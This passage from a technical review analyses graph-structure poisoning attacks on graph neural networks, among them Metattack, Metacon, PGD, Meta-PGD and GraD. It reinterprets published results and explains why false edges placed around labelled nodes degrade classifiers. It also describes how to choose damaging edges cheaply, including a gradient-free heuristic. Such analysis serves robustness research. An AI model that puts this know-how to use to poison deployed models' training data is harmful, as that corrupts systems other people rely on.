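A 5% budget allows about 399 edge changes on Cora-ML, 188 on Citeseer and 836 on PolBlogs. With that budget, Meta-Self raised the error rate by 7.9, 6.1 and 16.1 percentage points, respectively. DICE, which mixes the classes at random and knows every node's label, raised it by 1.4, 0.4 and 4.8 points. Random mixing therefore accounts for only a small part of the damage, even with full knowledge of the labels.

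Zügner and Günnemann describe the Cora-ML result as a relative increase of up to 48% in the misclassification rate. The rate rose by 7.9 percentage points, from 16.6% to 24.5%, as accuracy fell from 83.4% to 75.5%. Relative increases depend strongly on how well the model did before the attack. By the same calculation, the increase is 21% on Citeseer and about 250% on PolBlogs, where the GCN made few mistakes on the clean graph.

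On Cora-ML, 7.9 points is about 200 additional errors among 2,529 test nodes, or one for every two edges changed. The ratio was 0.6 errors per change on Citeseer and 0.2 on PolBlogs, which is denser. The targeted Nettack experiments of 2018 allowed an average of 7.7 changes per target node on Cora-ML, although many targets probably needed fewer to be misclassified.

Changing 1% of the edges had almost no effect on the citation graphs. Meta-Self's 80 changes on Cora-ML raised the misclassification rate by 0.4 points, and its 38 changes on Citeseer raised it by 0.7, which is within the uncertainty of the clean result. The rate rose clearly only on PolBlogs, from 6.4% to 11.4%. The paper's statement that Meta-Self can push accuracy below 50% refers to a GCN on Cora-ML with 25% of the edges changed, or nearly 2,000 edges, which an operator would have a fair chance of noticing.

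The strongest variant depends on the budget. Meta-Self beat Meta-Train on all three graphs at 5%. At 10%, Meta-Train was ahead on Cora-ML (37.3 against 34.5) and PolBlogs (28.7 against 26.1), while Meta-Self stayed well ahead on Citeseer. The PolBlogs gap is uncertain because Meta-Train's result there has an interval of ± 3.6. The paper's overall ranking, which averages over graphs and victims, also puts Meta-Self first at 5% and Meta-Train narrowly first at 10% among the attacks that don't see the test labels.

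The two attacks that ignore retraining performed very differently. The first-order attack was weaker than DICE on every graph at 5%, which fits the earlier argument that most of the useful signal is in the indirect term. Nettack also keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, but it reached 31.9% on Citeseer with one change per random target, doing more than half as much damage as Meta-Self and nearly twice as much as Meta-Train. One likely reason is that Nettack computes the effect of flipping an edge on its target, whereas the first-order attack relies on a gradient. The experiments therefore don't establish that an attacker has to differentiate through training to do serious global harm. Nettack is a slow way to do it, though, because its computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes. It didn't finish within three days on Cora-ML or PolBlogs, or on any graph at 10%.

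### Transfer to other models

The second table gives misclassification rates for the other two victim models with 5% of edges changed. It includes a version of Meta-Self in which the surrogate trained for only 10 steps before each flip.

| Victim | Graph | Clean | DICE | Meta-Self, 100 steps | Meta-Self, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLN | Cora-ML | 17.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| CLN | Citeseer | 28.3 | 29.1 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
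| CLN | PolBlogs | 7.6 | 11.2 | 17.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepWalk | Cora-ML | 20.3 | 22.8 | 28.1 | 31.5 |
| DeepWalk | Citeseer | 34.8 | 39.1 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| DeepWalk | PolBlogs | 5.3 | 10.2 | 59.0 | 16.8 |

The attack transferred to the CLN in every case but did less damage. On Cora-ML, the CLN lost 3.0 points and the GCN lost 7.9. At 10%, the losses were 5.6 and 17.9 points. A victim model that differs from the surrogate can evidently avoid much of the damage, even if it also relies on neighbours.

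The attacks affected DeepWalk inconsistently. The paper's abstract reports that the perturbations transfer even to unsupervised embeddings, and they did on Cora-ML and PolBlogs. On Citeseer, however, Meta-Self did not raise DeepWalk's error rate, while DICE raised it by 4.3 points and Nettack by 6.4. Meta-Self with 10 inner steps raised it more than any of these attacks.

The PolBlogs error rate of 59.0% is stranger still, because random guessing between two classes gives 50%. At 10%, Meta-Train raised the error rate to 73.7%, so swapping the classifier's two answers would make it right 73.7% of the time. The embeddings must still separate the two political camps fairly well, with the classifier assigning the labels the wrong way round. This could happen if the attack connected the labelled blogs to the opposite camp, moving their vectors to the wrong side. Zügner and Günnemann did not investigate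 this.

As with the GCN, shortening the inner training sometimes strengthened the attack and sometimes weakened it. It weakened the attack on both victim models on PolBlogs, but produced the strongest attack on DeepWalk on both citation graphs. An attacker could not know in advance which setting would work better against an unknown victim model.

### When the graph becomes a liability

A GCN is useful only if the edges improve its predictions, so Zügner and Günnemann compared the poisoned models with logistic regression on the node features alone. On Citeseer, this baseline classifies each paper by its words and ignores the citations. Changing the edges cannot affect it, so it is a natural fallback for an operator who distrusts the graph.

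On the clean Citeseer graph, the GCN and the CLN were both more accurate than logistic regression. After Meta-Self changed 5% of the edges, both were less accurate than logistic regression, so an operator would have done better to ignore the edges. The paper shows the logistic regression result only as a bar in a chart, but the order of the results places its accuracy between 67.8% (the poisoned CLN) and 71.5% (the clean GCN).

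That range also explains why the crossover came so early. On Citeseer, the edges raised the GCN's accuracy by less than four points, and the attack lowered it by six. The GCN would stay ahead after the same loss on a dataset where citations contribute more. In Kipf and Welling's experiments on the other version of Cora, with far fewer labels, the edges added 26 points. The 2019 comparison covers only Citeseer, and PolBlogs has no features on which to train the baseline. The abstract's claim that poisoned networks do worse than a classifier without the graph thus rests on one dataset, where the edges add unusually little accuracy.

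### An attacker who sees part of the graph

The main experiments assume that the attacker sees every node and edge. To relax this, Zügner and Günnemann built a subgraph containing 30% of the nodes, about 840 on Cora-ML and 630 on Citeseer. They started from the labelled nodes and added randomly chosen neighbours until they reached that size. They ran the attack on the subgraph, copied the edge changes into the full graph and trained the victims there. These are the misclassification rates with a 10% budget:

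| Attack on the subgraph | GCN, Cora-ML | CLN, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | CLN, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 16.6 ± 0.3 | 17.3 ± 0.3 | 28.5 ± 0.8 | 28.3 ± 0.8 |
| Approximate meta-gradient | 21.4 ± 0.7 | 22.4 ± 0.4 | 30.9 ± 0.7 | 31.4 ± 0.7 |
| Full meta-gradient | 21.2 ± 0.6 | 20.8 ± 0.3 | 28.7 ± 0.3 | 31.4 ± 0.5 |

The paper concludes that the attacks consistently increase the misclassification rate across datasets and models. Seven of the eight results support this. The exception is the full meta-gradient against the GCN on Citeseer, where the rise from 28.5% to 28.7% is well inside the interval around the clean result. The small rise is also odd, because the same poisoned graphs raised the CLN's misclassification rate by 3.1 points, whereas with full knowledge and a 10% budget the attack had raised the GCN's rate on Citeseer more than the CLN's. The value may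 be due to chance or a misprint, and the paper doesn't comment on it.

The attack was much less effective when the attacker could see only the subgraph. With access to the whole graph and the same nominal budget, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML by 17.9 points, to 34.5%, compared with an increase of 4.6 points from the subgraph. On Citeseer, the whole-graph attack raised the error rate by 10.1 points.

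Even so, the restricted attacker had a large advantage, because its subgraph contained every labelled node and otherwise only nodes near them. Yoon and colleagues found the largest indirect terms around these nodes, so the attacker kept the region that mattered most. A random 30% of the graph, with most of the labelled nodes missing, would be a harder test.

### Stronger attacks and larger graphs

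A successful attack proves that a harmful graph exists within the budget. For Cora-ML, such a graph lowers a standard GCN's accuracy by about eight points. The paper's own results show that an attacker can do more damage than this with 399 changes. With the same budget on the same graph, Meta-Self lowered accuracy by five more points when it used 10 inner steps instead of 100.

Another comparison suggests that the search misses better attacks. On Cora-ML at 5%, the attack that used the true test labels was weaker than Meta-Self, which used imperfect pseudo-labels (21.0% against 24.5%). More accurate labels should not weaken an attack that searches well, though some of the difference may arise in the transfer from surrogate to GCN. One possible cause is that nodes the model already misclassifies have a high loss under the true labels, so the attack uses edge changes to make those predictions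 worse.

The other case is an attack on Citeseer that could change either an edge or a word in a paper's features at each step. With 10% changes, it raised the GCN's error rate to 37.2%, slightly less than the 38.6% from changing edges alone, though the difference is small enough to be noise. Zügner and Günnemann attribute it to counting an edge change and a feature change equally toward the limit when an edge probably matters more. But the attack could still have changed only edges, so an ideal search would have done at least as well.

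There is much less evidence on the effect of graph size. On PubMed, the largest graph in the paper, a 5% budget allows about 2,200 edge changes. A-Meta-Self raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE. A-Meta-Self did no better than DICE against the CLN (16.4% versus 16.6%), but it raised DeepWalk's misclassification rate from 21.8% to 27.4%, compared with 25.1% for DICE.

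The attack on the larger graph used an approximation, which alone could explain the smaller effect on the GCN, so the result is weak evidence that larger graphs are safer. On Citeseer, the approximate attack, A-Meta-Self, raised the GCN's error rate by only 0.1 points, while the full meta-gradient raised it by 6.1. The 2019 experiments did not test graphs larger than PubMed. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) describes attacks that retrain the surrogate from scratch after each edge flip as unrealistic to scale to large datasets. That claim is about how much computation the attacker needs, and it leaves open how well a GCN would perform if trained on such a graph with a well-chosen 5% of false edges.

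## Which edges the attack changes and why they do damage

The meta-gradient scores an edge partly by how it changes the weights that a model learns. Zügner and Günnemann checked whether the damage really comes about in this way. They changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, nearly 2,000, and trained one GCN on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph. A GCN's weight matrices have the same size whatever the edges are, so each model can also make predictions on the other's graph. This gives four accuracies:

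| | Clean weights | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Predictions on the poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Most of the damage arises in training. A model that was trained before the attack and keeps its clean weights loses only two points of accuracy when it makes predictions on the graph with the 2,000 changes. With poisoned weights, accuracy falls by 33 points even when the model makes its predictions on the clean graph. When both the weights and the graph are poisoned, the loss is 45 points, and the weights account for between 33 and 43 of them, depending on whether one swaps the weights or the graph first.

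The paper gives single values without intervals, and the 25% budget is five times that of its main tests. It is also odd that changing so many edges has so little effect on a soundly trained model. The location of the changed edges explains this, but that explanation emerged only a few years later.

### Classes, path lengths and degrees

On Cora-ML, most of Meta-Self's changes either inserted edges between nodes of different classes (71.4%) or deleted edges between nodes of the same class (15.3%). The rest were insertions within a class (9.4%) and deletions between classes (3.9%). Zügner and Günnemann concluded that this pattern can't fully explain the damage. DICE makes only the first two kinds of change, yet at a 5% budget it did less than a fifth of Meta-Self's damage to the GCN.

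Random changes would also produce high percentages. If Cora-ML's seven classes were equal in size, 86% of random pairs of nodes would belong to different classes, close to the 88% among Meta-Self's insertions. Most existing edges join nodes of the same class, so random deletions would also fall mostly within classes. Yoon and colleagues found that DICE, which uses the labels to choose edges, did little more damage than adding and deleting edges at random. With 5% of edges changed, GCN accuracy was 82.3% under DICE and 82.7% under random changes on Cora, and 73.1% and 73.3% on Citeseer.

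Zügner and Günnemann then compared the inserted edges with the original graph on three structural measures: the length of the shortest path between two nodes before the attack joined them, the betweenness of the edge (how many of the graph's shortest paths run along it) and the degrees of its ends. None of these measures clearly separated false edges from ordinary ones, though the attack tended slightly to join nodes that were far apart and had few neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann did not determine what makes the edges so destructive, but noted that knowing this could let an attacker avoid computing the computationally demanding meta-gradient or help a defender detect the attack.

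Zügner and colleagues describe their 2020 journal article, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks: Perturbations and their Patterns*, as the extended version of their 2018 paper on Nettack. They claim to be the first to identify important patterns in attacks on graph neural networks, as a step towards detecting such attacks. Since Nettack targets single nodes, the article does not settle the question about Metattack.

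### Nearly every change touches a labelled node

None of these measures accounts for which nodes have labels. Zhan and Pei (2021) presented case studies of Metattack's changes, and their later article, *Dealing with the Unevenness*, describes an uneven spread of changes over the graph. Yoon and colleagues counted the changes on Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes labelled and a 5% budget. Their counts include fractions, presumably because they averaged over runs.

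| | Both ends labelled | One end labelled | Neither end labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all node pairs | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | 7.0 | 55.0 | 115.5 |

If Metattack had picked node pairs at random, about 148 of its 182 changes would have added or removed an edge between two unlabelled nodes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, found the same concentration around training nodes on Cora, where only 15 of 1,013 changes had both ends outside the training set, even with a 20% budget.

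This explains the odd result of the weight swap. If the 2,000 changes to Cora-ML followed the same pattern, each labelled node had about seven changed edges and each unlabelled node had fewer than one. Nodes in this graph have 5.7 neighbours on average. The test nodes keep most of their true neighbours, so a model with clean weights still classifies them well.

The two PGD (projected gradient descent) attacks in the table don't differentiate through training, yet a third of PGD's changes touched a labelled node, compared with the 19% expected from random choice. Li and colleagues also found that PGD's choice depends on where the attacker measures the loss. On Cora with a 10% budget, 99.8% of its changes touched a labelled node when it used the loss on labelled nodes, and 26% did when it used pseudo-labels. These results weaken the conclusion Yoon and colleagues draw from comparing PGD with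 Metattack, that the skew towards labelled nodes is specific to meta-gradients. Metattack is unusual because it concentrates on labelled nodes even though Meta-Self measures the damage on unlabelled ones.

### The skew as a bias: Metacon

Yoon and colleagues trace the skew to the indirect term of the meta-gradient, which favours edges around labelled nodes because the surrogate trains only on those nodes. An edge that touches a labelled node also affects it much more than one that ends nearby. Suppose every node has three links, counting the false one, and each averaging step gives a quarter of the weight to each link and a quarter to the node itself. If the false edge ends at the labelled node, a quarter of that node's two-step average comes from the far side of the edge. If it ends at one of the node's neighbours, only a sixteenth does.

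Two ablations support this explanation. The first removed the indirect term by fixing the surrogate's weights. The share of changes between unlabelled nodes then rose, and the share around labelled nodes fell. The second labelled more nodes and counted changes relative to the number of existing edges in each group. Changes between unlabelled nodes generally became more common as the training set grew.

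The first ablation is awkward for anyone who regards the skew as a fault, because the attack also lost much of its strength. Yoon and colleagues therefore keep the gradient through training and change what the surrogate trains on. Their attack, Metacon, adds a second loss that covers the unlabelled nodes. It makes a copy of the graph with some edges randomly dropped and compares the surrogate's predicted probabilities $p_u$ for node $u$ in the original with its probabilities $\hat p_u$ in the copy:

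$$\ell(u)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq u}\frac{e^{s(p_u,\hat p_k)}+e^{s(\hat p_u,\hat p_k)}}{e^{s(p_u,\hat p_u)}}\Big).$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity. The loss is low when a node gets similar predictions in both versions and different nodes get different predictions. Surrogate training minimises the usual cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the sum of $\ell(u)$ over unlabelled nodes, while the attack loss is unchanged. Edges between unlabelled nodes now affect the simulated training, so their indirect term is no longer close to zero.

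This kind of loss, called contrastive, needs no labels. Yoon and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on the cross-entropy if the surrogate is linear, the classes are balanced and the mean predictions agree in both versions. Real citation graphs meet these conditions only roughly. The attack that uses this loss, Metacon-S, compares all pairs of nodes, which takes 22.4 GB of memory on Cora, against 5.5 GB for Metattack. A variant, Metacon-D, needs 6.3 GB. It penalises the distance between a node's two predictions, too little variation in each class's probability across nodes, and correlation between the classes' probabilities.

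These are the GCN's accuracies in per cent after each attack changed 5% of the edges, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Graph | Clean | Metattack | Metacon-S | Metacon-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6 ± 0.3 | 76.9 ± 0.6 | 75.4 ± 1.5 | 75.3 ± 1.1 |
| Citeseer | 73.9 ± 0.5 | 65.9 ± 1.3 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 63.9 ± 0.8 |
| PolBlogs | 95.0 ± 0.8 | 76.6 ± 0.5 | 75.1 ± 0.5 | 75.2 ± 0.6 |
| Cora-ML | 85.3 ± 1.1 | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 76.0 ± 1.2 | 75.7 ± 0.8 |

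Metacon was stronger on all four graphs, by 0.4 to 2.0 points, though on Cora-ML the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Metacon also had an advantage in tuning, because Yoon and colleagues searched for its best $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and the best share of edges to drop, but ran the other attacks with their published settings. At $\lambda=0$ Metacon is the same as Metattack, so a search over $\lambda$ was unlikely to produce a weaker attack. However, Yoon and colleagues report that Metacon beat Metattack over a range of settings on Cora and Citeseer.

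On Citeseer, the two laboratories' results differ by more than the gain. With 5% of edges changed by Metattack and 10% of nodes labelled, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.1%, while Yoon and colleagues measured 65.9%. On Cora, their results agree to within one percentage point.

Metacon-S also did more damage than Metattack to GraphSAGE and GAT, two graph neural networks that combine neighbours' features differently from a GCN. It lowered their accuracy by 0.5 to 3.0 points more than Metattack did on the three citation graphs, but was slightly weaker on PolBlogs. On Reddit, a graph of 231,443 nodes, Yoon and colleagues attacked pieces of the graph separately and changed 0.05% of the edges. Accuracy fell from 95.17% to 95.04% under Metattack and to 94.94% under Metacon-D.

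It isn't obvious why Metacon works. A victim GCN trains only on labelled nodes, so Metattack correctly gives distant edges between unlabelled nodes no indirect effect. Metacon gives them one by simulating a kind of training that the victim doesn't do. The gain may instead come from false edges between unlabelled nodes spoiling predictions directly, or the additional loss may produce a surrogate whose gradients rank all edges better. As a control, Yoon and colleagues used a second loss that trained the surrogate to predict the graph's edges. This loss also covers unlabelled nodes, but it made the attack weaker on the three citation graphs (on Citeseer, accuracy was 70.2% instead of 65.9%), so including those nodes is not enough on its own to strengthen the attack.

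*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2022) attributes the wasted budget to a different cause. It shows that cross-entropy produces larger gradients from nodes where the model has low confidence in the labelled class, including nodes it already misclassifies. The paper's attack, GraD, corrects this bias. In the counts by Yoon and colleagues, GraD's changes were as concentrated on labelled nodes as Metattack's, yet GraD equalled Metacon-S on PolBlogs and came within 0.1 points of it on Cora-ML.

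### The skew as the source of the damage

Li and colleagues think the attack is strong because it concentrates on labelled nodes. A classifier does badly when its training data differ from the data it has to classify, and false edges can create such a difference within a single graph. They describe each node by its community feature, the average over the node and its neighbours:

$$\tilde x_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}x_j,$$

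where $\mathcal N_i$ includes $i$. On a clean graph, they assume that labelled and test nodes of the same class have the same distribution of $\tilde x$. The distribution shift that an attack causes is then

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x\mid y=c),\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x\mid y=c)\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of classes and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are.

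Their main theorem concerns an idealised graph with two classes and normally distributed features. Every node has $k$ neighbours, and a share $h$ of them belong to its own class. The attacker inserts cross-class edges among the labelled nodes, as many as a fraction $\beta$ of the existing edges. If a fraction $t$ of the nodes have labels, each labelled node gains $\beta k/t$ neighbours of the wrong class, so the shift is larger when the training set is smaller.

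Suppose each node has $k=4$ neighbours, a fraction $h=0.8$ of them share its class, and the attacker has a 5% budget. On the clean graph, a node and its same-class neighbours make up 84% of the average the model computes for that node. If 10% of nodes are labelled, the attack gives each labelled node two neighbours from other classes, which lowers this share to 60%. If half the nodes are labelled, the share falls only to 78%. Test nodes stay at 84% in both cases, so the model trains on averages that are more mixed than the ones it has to classify.

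The same arithmetic helps explain why most changes are insertions. Adding one neighbour of the wrong class lowers the right-class share from 84% to 70%, while removing one of the right class lowers it to 80%. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for small budgets. They also tested whether the preference arises only because sparse graphs have few edges to delete, using a dense graph of two 150-node classes with every pair inside a class linked. With a 10% budget, Metattack still made 2,087 insertions and 163 deletions. A node with many neighbours also has a more stable average, which fits the slight preference for low-degree nodes in the 2019 analysis.

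The theorems are about the shift and don't establish how much accuracy a trained GCN loses. The main one also assumes that both ends of each false edge are labelled, whereas Metattack mostly picks edges with one labelled end. The experiments are better evidence:

- Li and colleagues took the edges that Metattack had placed between labelled and unlabelled nodes and made them one-way. When only the labelled nodes received features through them, the attack was stronger than the original on Cora and Citeseer. When only the unlabelled nodes did, it was much weaker.
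- They restricted DICE on Cora to changes around labelled nodes, and it did clearly more damage. So did random changes under the same restriction.
- They ran Metattack and PGD without telling them which nodes had labels. The damage shrank to nearly that of random changes.

The 2019 experiments could not test the last result, because the victim always trained on the same labelled nodes that the attacker had used to plan the attack. *Dealing with the Unevenness* describes a simple defence that exploits the attack's dependence on those nodes by training the model on the validation nodes instead.

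When few nodes have labels, Metattack does more damage if the training set is smaller, as the theory predicts. With a 5% budget on Cora, it lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.2 points when 10% of the nodes had labels, and by 17.4 points on the public split, which has 20 labelled nodes per class. Li and colleagues then enlarged the training set further. With half the nodes labelled, Metattack spread its changes almost evenly over the graph, and with 90% labelled it concentrated them on the few test nodes. With a 10% budget, it lowered accuracy by 11.9 points with 10% labelled, 4.2 with half labelled and 14.3 with 90% labelled. PGD using the loss on labelled nodes kept attacking the training set at every size, and did almost no damage once most nodes had labels.

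Location can't explain everything, though, as another of their comparisons makes clear. These are results on Cora with a 10% budget, where the clean accuracy was 83.6%:

| Gradient | Loss measured on | Changes touching a labelled node | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through training | labelled nodes | 505 of 506 | 73.4% |
| Through training | pseudo-labels | 502 of 505 | 71.6% |
| Weights treated as constants | labelled nodes | 505 of 506 | 79.9% |
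| Weights treated as constants | pseudo-labels | 73 of 506 | 81.7% |

Both attacks that measured the loss on labelled nodes placed almost the same number of edges in the same part of the graph. The one that differentiated through training lowered the GCN's accuracy by 10.2 points, and the other lowered it by 3.6. So besides steering the attack towards labelled nodes, differentiating through training also picks much more damaging edges there.

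However, Li and colleagues built an attack that uses no gradients. It joins labelled nodes of below-average degree to low-degree nodes of other classes, using pseudo-labels where the true ones are unknown. On Citeseer it did about as much damage as Metattack, and with a 5% budget it took 0.06 seconds instead of 129. Metattack was unusually weak in their Citeseer runs, so matching it there is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the attack partly provides the shortcut that Zügner and Günnemann had hoped for.

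### Which experiment would decide

Both groups find the changes around labelled nodes, and both trace this to the gradient through training. Yoon and colleagues fault the earlier paper by Li and colleagues for not explaining the root cause, but Li and colleagues had also run versions without that gradient and seen the changes move away from the labelled nodes. The two groups disagree about what an attacker should do. Yoon and colleagues argue that an attack that ignores 81% of the node pairs misses harmful edges. Li and colleagues argue that an edge between two unlabelled nodes mostly wastes budget when few nodes have labels, and may even bring the test nodes' distribution closer to that of the altered training nodes.

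Metacon's higher damage doesn't show that concentrating changes around labelled nodes is a flaw, because Metacon changes both the surrogate's training and the location of the edges. A direct test would run Metacon with its contrastive surrogate and the same budget, but allow it to change only pairs with at least one labelled node. If it did less damage than the unrestricted version, the edges between unlabelled nodes would be contributing something, as Yoon and colleagues believe. If it did as much or more, the improvement would come from the surrogate, and the concentration would not be a flaw. Neither paper includes this run. The results for one-way edges and restricted DICE suggest that most of the damage would remain under this restriction, but they can't rule out a gain of one or two points from a few well-chosen edges between unlabelled nodes, which is about the size of Metacon's whole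 advantage.

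## Later attacks with other losses and optimisers

Metattack greedily picks which edges to change, measures damage with cross-entropy loss, bases each choice on one noisy gradient and stores a score for every pair of nodes. Later attacks mostly keep this scheme and change one of these features. Metacon, described above, changes the surrogate's training instead.

### Projected gradient steps

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, stopped choosing edges one at a time. Their attack gives each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair as it is and 1 flips it. Every step changes all the numbers together:

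$$s^{(t)}=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big[s^{(t-1)}-\eta_t\nabla f(s^{(t-1)})\big],\qquad \mathcal S=\Big\{s\in[0,1]^n:\ \sum_i s_i\le\Delta\Big\}.$$

Here $f$ is the loss the attacker wants to lower, for example the negative cross-entropy of a GCN with fixed weights, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$ moves the result to the nearest point within the budget $\Delta$ by subtracting the same amount $\mu$ from every number and clipping to the range from 0 to 1.

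Suppose the budget is two flips and a gradient step leaves four node pairs at 1.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Clipped to $[0,1]$, these values add up to 2.4, which is over the budget. Subtracting $\mu=0.15$ from each value before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2.

The attacker then needs a real graph, so each number is used as the probability of flipping that pair. Xu and colleagues draw 20 random graphs and keep the most harmful one that stays within the budget. In the example, the first pair always flips, and about 23% of draws exceed the budget because they flip all of the first three pairs.

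Unlike a greedy attack, this method can undo a choice that looked good early on. But it optimises a graph with fractional edges, and the whole-edge graphs drawn from it may do less harm.

Xu and colleagues compared projected gradient descent (PGD) with a greedy attack on a GCN with fixed weights. With 5% of edges changed, the greedy attack raised the misclassification rate on Cora from 18.2% to 25.2%, and PGD raised it to 28.0%. On Citeseer, the rate was 28.9% before the attack, 34.6% after the greedy attack and 36.0% after PGD. These are evasion results, so they don't measure the effect on a model retrained on the changed graph.

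### The min-max attack

For a model that retrains, Xu and colleagues proposed

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\ \max_{W}\ f(s,W).$$

If $f$ is the negative cross-entropy, maximising it over the weights $W$ means minimising the cross-entropy, which is ordinary training. The attacker therefore minimises the same function that training maximises. This is the case of the bilevel problem in which the attack loss is the negative of the training loss, and Meta-Train has the same form. However, Xu and colleagues sum $f$ over all nodes, while a victim trains only on the labelled ones. They also tried a margin loss of the kind Carlini and Wagner had used against image classifiers. With that loss, the inner problem trains the model on an objective that the victim doesn't use.

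The algorithm alternates between training the network on the current graph (for 20 steps in the experiments) and taking one projected gradient step on the edges with the weights held constant. It doesn't differentiate through training. That would be unnecessary if the attacker used the training loss and the weights exactly minimised it, because the indirect term of the meta-gradient would then be zero. But the attacker wants errors on the test nodes, and the training loss is only a proxy for those.

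The min-max attack's published results looked competitive with Meta-Self's, but the victim in this test used weights from the attack's own alternating loop, whereas an actual victim would train from scratch. On Cora, the attack raised the misclassification rate to 30.8%, against 29.6% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer, it reached 37.5% with the cross-entropy loss and 39.6% with the margin loss, against 39.7% for Meta-Self. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison is "not quite fair", because the weights from the loop may be poor and cause errors by themselves.

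In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues report that the alternating scheme is weaker even than transferring an evasion attack, where one attacks a GCN with fixed weights and then trains a new model on the resulting graph. Updating the weights during the attack therefore did not help here. One possible reason is that the loss is summed over all nodes. If the simulated model also fits its own guesses for the test nodes' labels, it resists false edges in ways that the real victim won't.

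### Meta-PGD

Meta-PGD, by Mujkanovic and colleagues, keeps the projected steps but follows the meta-gradient. In each iteration, it trains the surrogate on the graph with fractional edges, backpropagates through all the training steps, moves every flip value in the direction that raises the attack loss, and projects the values back onto the budget. At the end, it samples graphs with only whole edges and keeps the most harmful one.

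Metattack has to unroll one training run for each flip, so its running time grows with the budget, while Meta-PGD unrolls one for each iteration, however many edges it changes. However, because Metattack selects flips greedily, a single run with a large budget also produces the attack for every smaller budget. Meta-PGD needs a separate run for each.

On Cora-ML and Citeseer, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack, and that meta-gradient attacks almost always beat transferred evasion attacks. This agrees with Li and colleagues' earlier result that differentiating through training finds more damaging edges.

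Meta-PGD also needs more careful tuning, and an untuned run could easily make the attack look weaker than it is. Mujkanovic and colleagues sometimes had to clip large gradients, control the randomness in the simulated training, or start from a graph that another attack had already perturbed.

### Losses that stop attacking lost nodes

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy gains nothing by making a wrong prediction more wrong. The cross-entropy rewards exactly that. If $p$ is the probability a model gives to a node's labelled class (or pseudo-label), the chain rule gives

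$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial a}=-\frac1p\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}$$

for an edge $a$. The factor $1/p$ is 10 for a node at 0.1 and 2.5 for a node at 0.4. The same small fall in confidence therefore counts four times as much at the first node, even though the model already misclassifies it.

GraD, the attack from *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, removes the factor by using $p$ itself as the loss to minimise. This adds no settings to tune.

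Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, had found the same fault a year earlier in evasion attacks. On large graphs, cross-entropy often rose while accuracy did not change. They argued that a loss for global attacks should ignore nodes the model already misclassifies and focus on correctly classified nodes near the decision boundary. They proved that a greedy attack with such a loss finds the best possible set of nodes, under the simplifying assumptions that the attacked nodes don't influence one another and that the number of flips a node requires depends only on its margin, the gap between the probabilities of its true class and its strongest rival.

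The losses are easier to compare by how hard each one pushes down the labelled class's logit, its score before the softmax. These values follow from the formulas for a node with two possible classes:

| Loss | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.4$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
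| Confidence (GraD) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to nodes that are already misclassified. Its gradient with respect to the true-class logit is 1.5 times as large for a node with a true-class probability of 0.1 as for one at 0.4. This is less than the factor of four for the gradient with respect to the probability itself, because the probability of a node at 0.1 is harder to move. The Carlini-Wagner loss ignores misclassified nodes, but it gives a node at 0.95 as much weight as one at 0.6, so an attack can use its whole budget on confident nodes without changing a prediction.

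Masked cross-entropy, which counts only correctly classified nodes, meets both of Geisler and colleagues' requirements when there are two classes. It made a greedy attack more than 200% stronger but hardly helped PGD. With PGD, once the model misclassifies a node, the false edges around it no longer receive any gradient. The projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from their values, so the values shrink and the model can classify the node correctly again.

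Geisler and colleagues therefore proposed the tanh margin,

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\ne y}z_c-z_y\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $y$ is the true class. It keeps pushing for a while after a node becomes misclassified, until the node is safely on the wrong side, and then levels off. Mujkanovic and colleagues used it in many of their attacks, and *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses it as well.

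With two classes, GraD's loss is nearly the same as the tanh margin loss. If $m$ is the labelled class's logit minus the other class's logit, the confidence in the labelled class is $p=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(m/2)\big)$, so lowering it is the same as raising the tanh margin computed with half the logit gap. The two losses differ more when there are several wrong classes.

### How much the loss changes the damage

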